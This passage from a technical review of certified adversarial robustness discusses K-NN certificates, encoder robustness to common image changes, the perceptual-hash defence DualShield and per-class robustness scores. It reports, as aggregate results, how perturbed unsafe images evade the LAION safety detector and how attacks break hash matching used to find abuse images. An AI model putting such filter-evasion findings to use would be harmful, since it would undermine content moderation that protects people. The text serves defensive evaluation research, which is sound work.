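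A certificate in one norm may also cover very little in another. In *Position*, a critique of certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) calculate that for inputs with d features, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.036, about a third of the budget of 0.1 in Wang and colleagues' 2019 experiments. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists attacks that bypass certified defences, without refuting their proofs, by making changes outside the pixel norm ball.

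Many changes come from ordinary image processing or bad weather, with no attacker involved. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, apply nine kinds to six large image encoders from OpenAI and Meta. They also measure the accuracy of two classifiers built on such encoders. One uses CLIP to compare an image with the names of the classes, and the other trains a single layer on the output of Meta's DINOv2. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over a range of strengths for each change:

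| | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Defocus | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |

These losses are not comparable with attack error, because an image counts as a full attack error if any permitted change works, whereas an image that fails only at the highest strength counts as only part of an error in an average. The share of images that fail at one or more strengths is at least as high as the average error and probably higher.

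Liu and colleagues test the encoders themselves by measuring how far the embeddings of an image's altered versions spread out, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. Under JPEG compression, the average radius is 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. Under defocus, DINOv2 has the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP, so a ranking based on one kind of change may not hold for another.

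This radius can help show whether a nearest-neighbour label is robust. The unaltered image is one of the versions, so every other version's embedding lies within twice the radius of its embedding. With a radius of 0.084, the embedding moves by at most 0.168. If half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong-label and right-label embeddings is larger than that, the 1-NN label stays correct at every strength tested. An evaluator could count the images that pass this check, but the count would not prove robustness at strengths between the tested ones.

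### What the attacker knows

Croce and colleagues' screening test shows how much attack error can depend on the attacker's knowledge. LAION-5B is a public collection of images and captions for training neural networks. Its creators removed about 176 million images from it with a detector built from a small classifier on top of CLIP embeddings. Croce and colleagues tested this detector on unsafe images that an attacker had altered, by at most 8/255 in any colour value, to pass as safe.

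The detector recognises 99.6% of the unaltered unsafe images. If the attacker knows the embedding model but not the classifier on top of it, accuracy falls to 28.2%. If the attacker knows both, it falls to zero. The attack error for the same detector and the same limit on changes to the image is therefore 71.8% or 100%, depending on what the attacker knows.

Croce and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic case, because embedding models are often public while the gallery or classifier built on them is not. That is a reasonable guess about today's attackers, but the result then depends on the gallery or classifier staying secret. Their detector, which uses R-CLIP-F and a 1-NN rule, recognises 98.4% of unsafe images without an attack and 82.8% with one. The second figure also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the gallery, so it should be compared with the LAION detector's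 28.2%, not its 0%.

Combining the two detectors raises accuracy on attacked unsafe images to 91.0%, but lowers accuracy on unaltered safe images to 89.6%, compared with 98.2% for the LAION detector alone. When the attacker alters safe images so that they look unsafe, the combination classifies only 9.3% of them correctly. An evaluation limited to unsafe images would not have revealed either weakness.

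### Changes to the gallery

A K-NN certificate holds only for the gallery used to compute it. In the six-point example with K = 1, the query at the origin had c(x) = 1.265 and ε*(x) = 1.333. Adding one wrong-label point at (0, 1.5) to the gallery doesn't change the query's label, since a right-label point at distance 1 is still nearer, so clean error stays the same. But c(x) drops to 0.347 and ε*(x) to 0.417. An attacker can now change the query's label within radius 1.0, which was provably impossible before.

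Only new wrong-label points can lower c(x), because each adds a column to the table of plane distances. After adding one to a 1-NN gallery, the evaluator needs to compute only the new column. The new c(x) is the smaller of that column's maximum and the old c(x).

Galleries change even without an attacker, for example when a face-recognition system enrols a new person. An attacker who can add entries is more dangerous than one who can only alter the query. For K = 1, adding a copy of an expected query with the wrong label causes that query to be misclassified even at radius zero. For K = 11, six such copies are enough. Wang and colleagues did not account for added entries when they measured the three errors for ARML.

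### A test that also counts false matches

Changing the gallery can also protect a system. Sun, Kim and colleagues do this in *Double Down on Defense* (2026) for perceptual hashes, short codes that should be similar for similar-looking images. In their experiments, two images match if at most 20% of the bits in their codes differ. US platforms use such hashes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, to find known images of child sexual abuse, which they must report (*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, 2024). A missed match lets a known image back onto the platform, and a false match could bring an innocent user under suspicion.

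The defence, DualShield, has two parts. Before someone publishes an image, the system alters it by up to 16/255 in each colour value so that modified copies will be harder to disguise. The public sees this altered version, and the platform stores it as the reference. When a user later uploads an image, the system compares many noisy copies of the upload and the reference, and takes a majority vote on whether they match. The vote is a form of randomized smoothing, so it comes with a certificate for changes to the upload while the reference stays fixed.

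Sun, Kim and colleagues tested eight hashes on photographs and generated images. For each hash, the attacks used 300 pairs of images that should match, with ℓ2 limits of 40, 90 and 180. Without a defence, white-box attacks broke 98.6% of the matches on average and black-box attacks 20.6%. The vote alone reduced these figures to 43.8% and 18.0%. Altering the reference images as well reduced them to 11.8% and 1.3%, and raised the mean certified radius from 0.252 to 0.299. The hash and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so the second improvement comes entirely from the images. (It isn't purely an effect of the gallery, because the attacker also starts from the altered image.)

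The results with both parts of the defence vary widely between hashes. The first three numerical columns are percentages, and SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 if the published image is identical to the original.

| Hash | Matches broken by white-box attack | Matches broken by ordinary changes | Unrelated images that match | Mean certified radius | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 20.6 | 7.7 | 0.00 | 0.2987 | 0.74 |
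| DINOHash | 14.0 | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.2993 | 0.70 |
| HybridHash | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.2993 | 0.73 |
| SSCD | 3.3 | 23.6 | 0.00 | 0.2993 | 0.68 |
| SimDINO | 43.7 | 8.9 | 0.00 | 0.2993 | 0.64 |
| ViT2Hash | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0.00 | 0.2993 | 0.63 |
| C-PDNA | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.65 | 0.2993 | 0.92 |
| C-PDQ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.00 | 0.2993 | 0.99 |

C-PDQ has the best result in every column except the one for unrelated images, where it matches every pair. That makes it useless in this configuration, much like a metric that puts all inputs at distance zero. Its perfect scores still count towards the averages. Without C-PDQ, the average success rate of white-box attacks on the defended hashes would be 13.5% instead of 11.8%.

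The certified radii are nearly identical because seven of the eight hashes reach the largest radius the procedure can return. With noise of standard deviation 0.10, 5,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, that maximum is 0.2993, which an image pair gets if all 5,000 comparisons agree. With 100,000 copies the maximum would be about 0.38, and differences between the hashes might appear.

The certified radius is also tiny for images of this size. Changing every colour value in a 512 × 512 image by one level out of 256 gives an ℓ2 length of 3.5, almost twelve times the radius. The smallest attack limit, 40, is more than 130 times the radius. At that limit, white-box attacks break only 0.09% of matches on average, but nothing is certified, so the robust error could be almost anything. The protocol for the white-box attack doesn't mention averaging the gradient over noisy copies, which helped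 Zhang and colleagues break another noisy defence, so a stronger attack may well exist.

The defence makes matches more likely to break under ordinary changes, an effect that neither attacks nor certificates measure. Averaged over the eight hashes, the mildest compression, cropping, rotation, blur and similar changes in the study break 0.25% of matches without the defence and 6.0% with it. For SSCD, a hash that Meta developed to detect copies, the defence raises the share broken by the mildest crop from 2.0% to 79.3%, and by the mildest rotation from 1.3% to 69.0%. Yet white-box attacks on the defended SSCD succeed only 10.0% of the time, even at the largest limit.

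Even a low rate of false matches can produce many of them in a large gallery. HybridHash matches 0.30% of unrelated pairs, which would mean an average of three false matches for every upload compared with 1,000 references. A hash with no false matches in 2,000 pairs could still have a true rate of 0.15%, or 1,500 false matches per upload in a gallery of a million images. The 2,000 pairs also come from only 100 images, so they contain less information than 2,000 independent pairs would.

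The published images are visibly different for several hashes, although Sun, Kim and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible. They acknowledge changes in texture for DINOHash and HybridHash, and suggest weakening the alteration where appearance matters, with some loss of robustness. Because they report each measurement separately, readers can decide which trade-offs are acceptable for their own application.

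### Averages over classes

The average error can be low even when the metric gives one class little protection. With ten equally common classes, a certified error of 0.1 may mean that 10% of the examples in each class lack a certificate, or that every example in one class does.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, look for such differences in 22 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each image, they subtract the network's highest confidence in a wrong label from its confidence in the right one, replace negative results with zero and multiply by about 1.25. They then average these scores within each class. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, "cat" has the lowest average in 13 and "dog" in the other four. An evaluator who looks at the weakest class may choose a different model from one who looks only at the overall average. One network has a higher overall average than another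 (0.488 versus 0.465) but a lower average for cats (0.218 versus 0.283).

For an ordinary network, the score can't be a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter a prediction, although Shah and colleagues describe it as one. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, the temperature, before computing the confidences changes the score but leaves every prediction, and therefore ε*, unchanged. On ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the best model's average score from 0.545 to 0.800. A low enough temperature would give nearly every correctly classified image a score close to 1.25, even one right beside the boundary. The class differences are real differences in confidence, but they aren't certified errors.

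Two of the five ImageNet models have a class with a score of 0.000, which Shah and colleagues interpret as zero certified robustness. The score could also mean that the network gets almost every image in the class wrong even without an attack. Clean error for that class would show which explanation is right.

They also find that models with higher average scores have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, though the inequality tends to be smaller relative to the average. Their version of the Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, is 0.105 for the CIFAR-10 model with the highest average (0.526) and 0.327 for one with an average of 0.126. So the results don't show that robustness has to make a classifier less fair.

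An evaluator who has kept the results for each input can calculate clean, attack and certified error for every class without rerunning anything. However, a test set of 1,000 inputs has only about 100 in each of ten classes, so the standard errors are roughly three times as large as for the full set.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater", mainly because an evaluator has the true label of each test input, while a system in use does not. The system can certify only that small changes to the input would not change the label it returns, and an attack may already have made that label wrong.

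In the six-point example, with its original gallery and K = 1, an attacker who moves the query from the origin to (0, 2) gets the wrong label. The plane formula then proves that no change smaller than 0.632 can restore the right label. An operator who sees only the altered query therefore gets a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

An operator who knows how far an attacker can change a query can sometimes rely on a certificate. For such an operator, Cullen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the only reliable information to act on is the absence of a certificate. Suppose no attacker can change a query by more than 0.5. The original query must then be within 0.5 of the one received, so a certificate of 0.632 proves that the classifier gives both the same label and that the attack failed. The classifier may still have been wrong about the original query, and clean error measures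 that risk. In the example the attacker moved the query by 2, so the certificate does not rule out a successful attack. For most applications nobody knows the attacker's limit. Someone uploading a banned image, for instance, cares only whether people can still recognise it.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that a promise of guaranteed robustness may lead organisations to neglect other protection. The first risk is small if the attacker already has the K-NN classifier's gallery and matrix, because the attacker can then compute the certificates too. The second is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues offer no evidence that it has happened.

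The case for certificates rests largely on attackers' repeated success against defences without them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted their methods got past ten detection methods in one study, seven of nine defences from a single conference in another, and all 13 defences in a third. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) presents proofs as a way to stop this cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) and *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) make similar arguments, the second in relation to self-driving cars. Sun, Kim and colleagues add that existing attacks may not have found a hash's weakest directions, while a certificate already covers them.

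This reply is correct about new attacks, but attacks aren't the only thing that changes. Wang and colleagues' exact 1-NN results for ARML prove that 77.8% of their MNIST test images resist every ℓ2 change up to 1.0. No future attack can alter that, but the proof doesn't cover a new gallery entry or a one-pixel shift. Certified radii are also often too small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that radii from randomized smoothing are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and DualShield's radius of 0.3 is an example. A certificate therefore adds to security where the operator can enforce its conditions, for instance by controlling the gallery and limiting how far an input can differ from a trusted measurement.

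Provable defences are also often impractical because they need so much computation, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale cleanly to larger ones. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes the use of such defences in real systems as selective and incremental, since speed and usefulness may matter more to operators than robustness.

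With DualShield, for example, certifying one pair of images takes 5,100 noisy comparisons, and a platform may have to check each upload against millions of references. It could use an ordinary hash to pick out a few likely references and run the vote only on those. But the certificate wouldn't cover that first step, and if an attacker kept the right reference off the shortlist, the platform would never run the vote on it.
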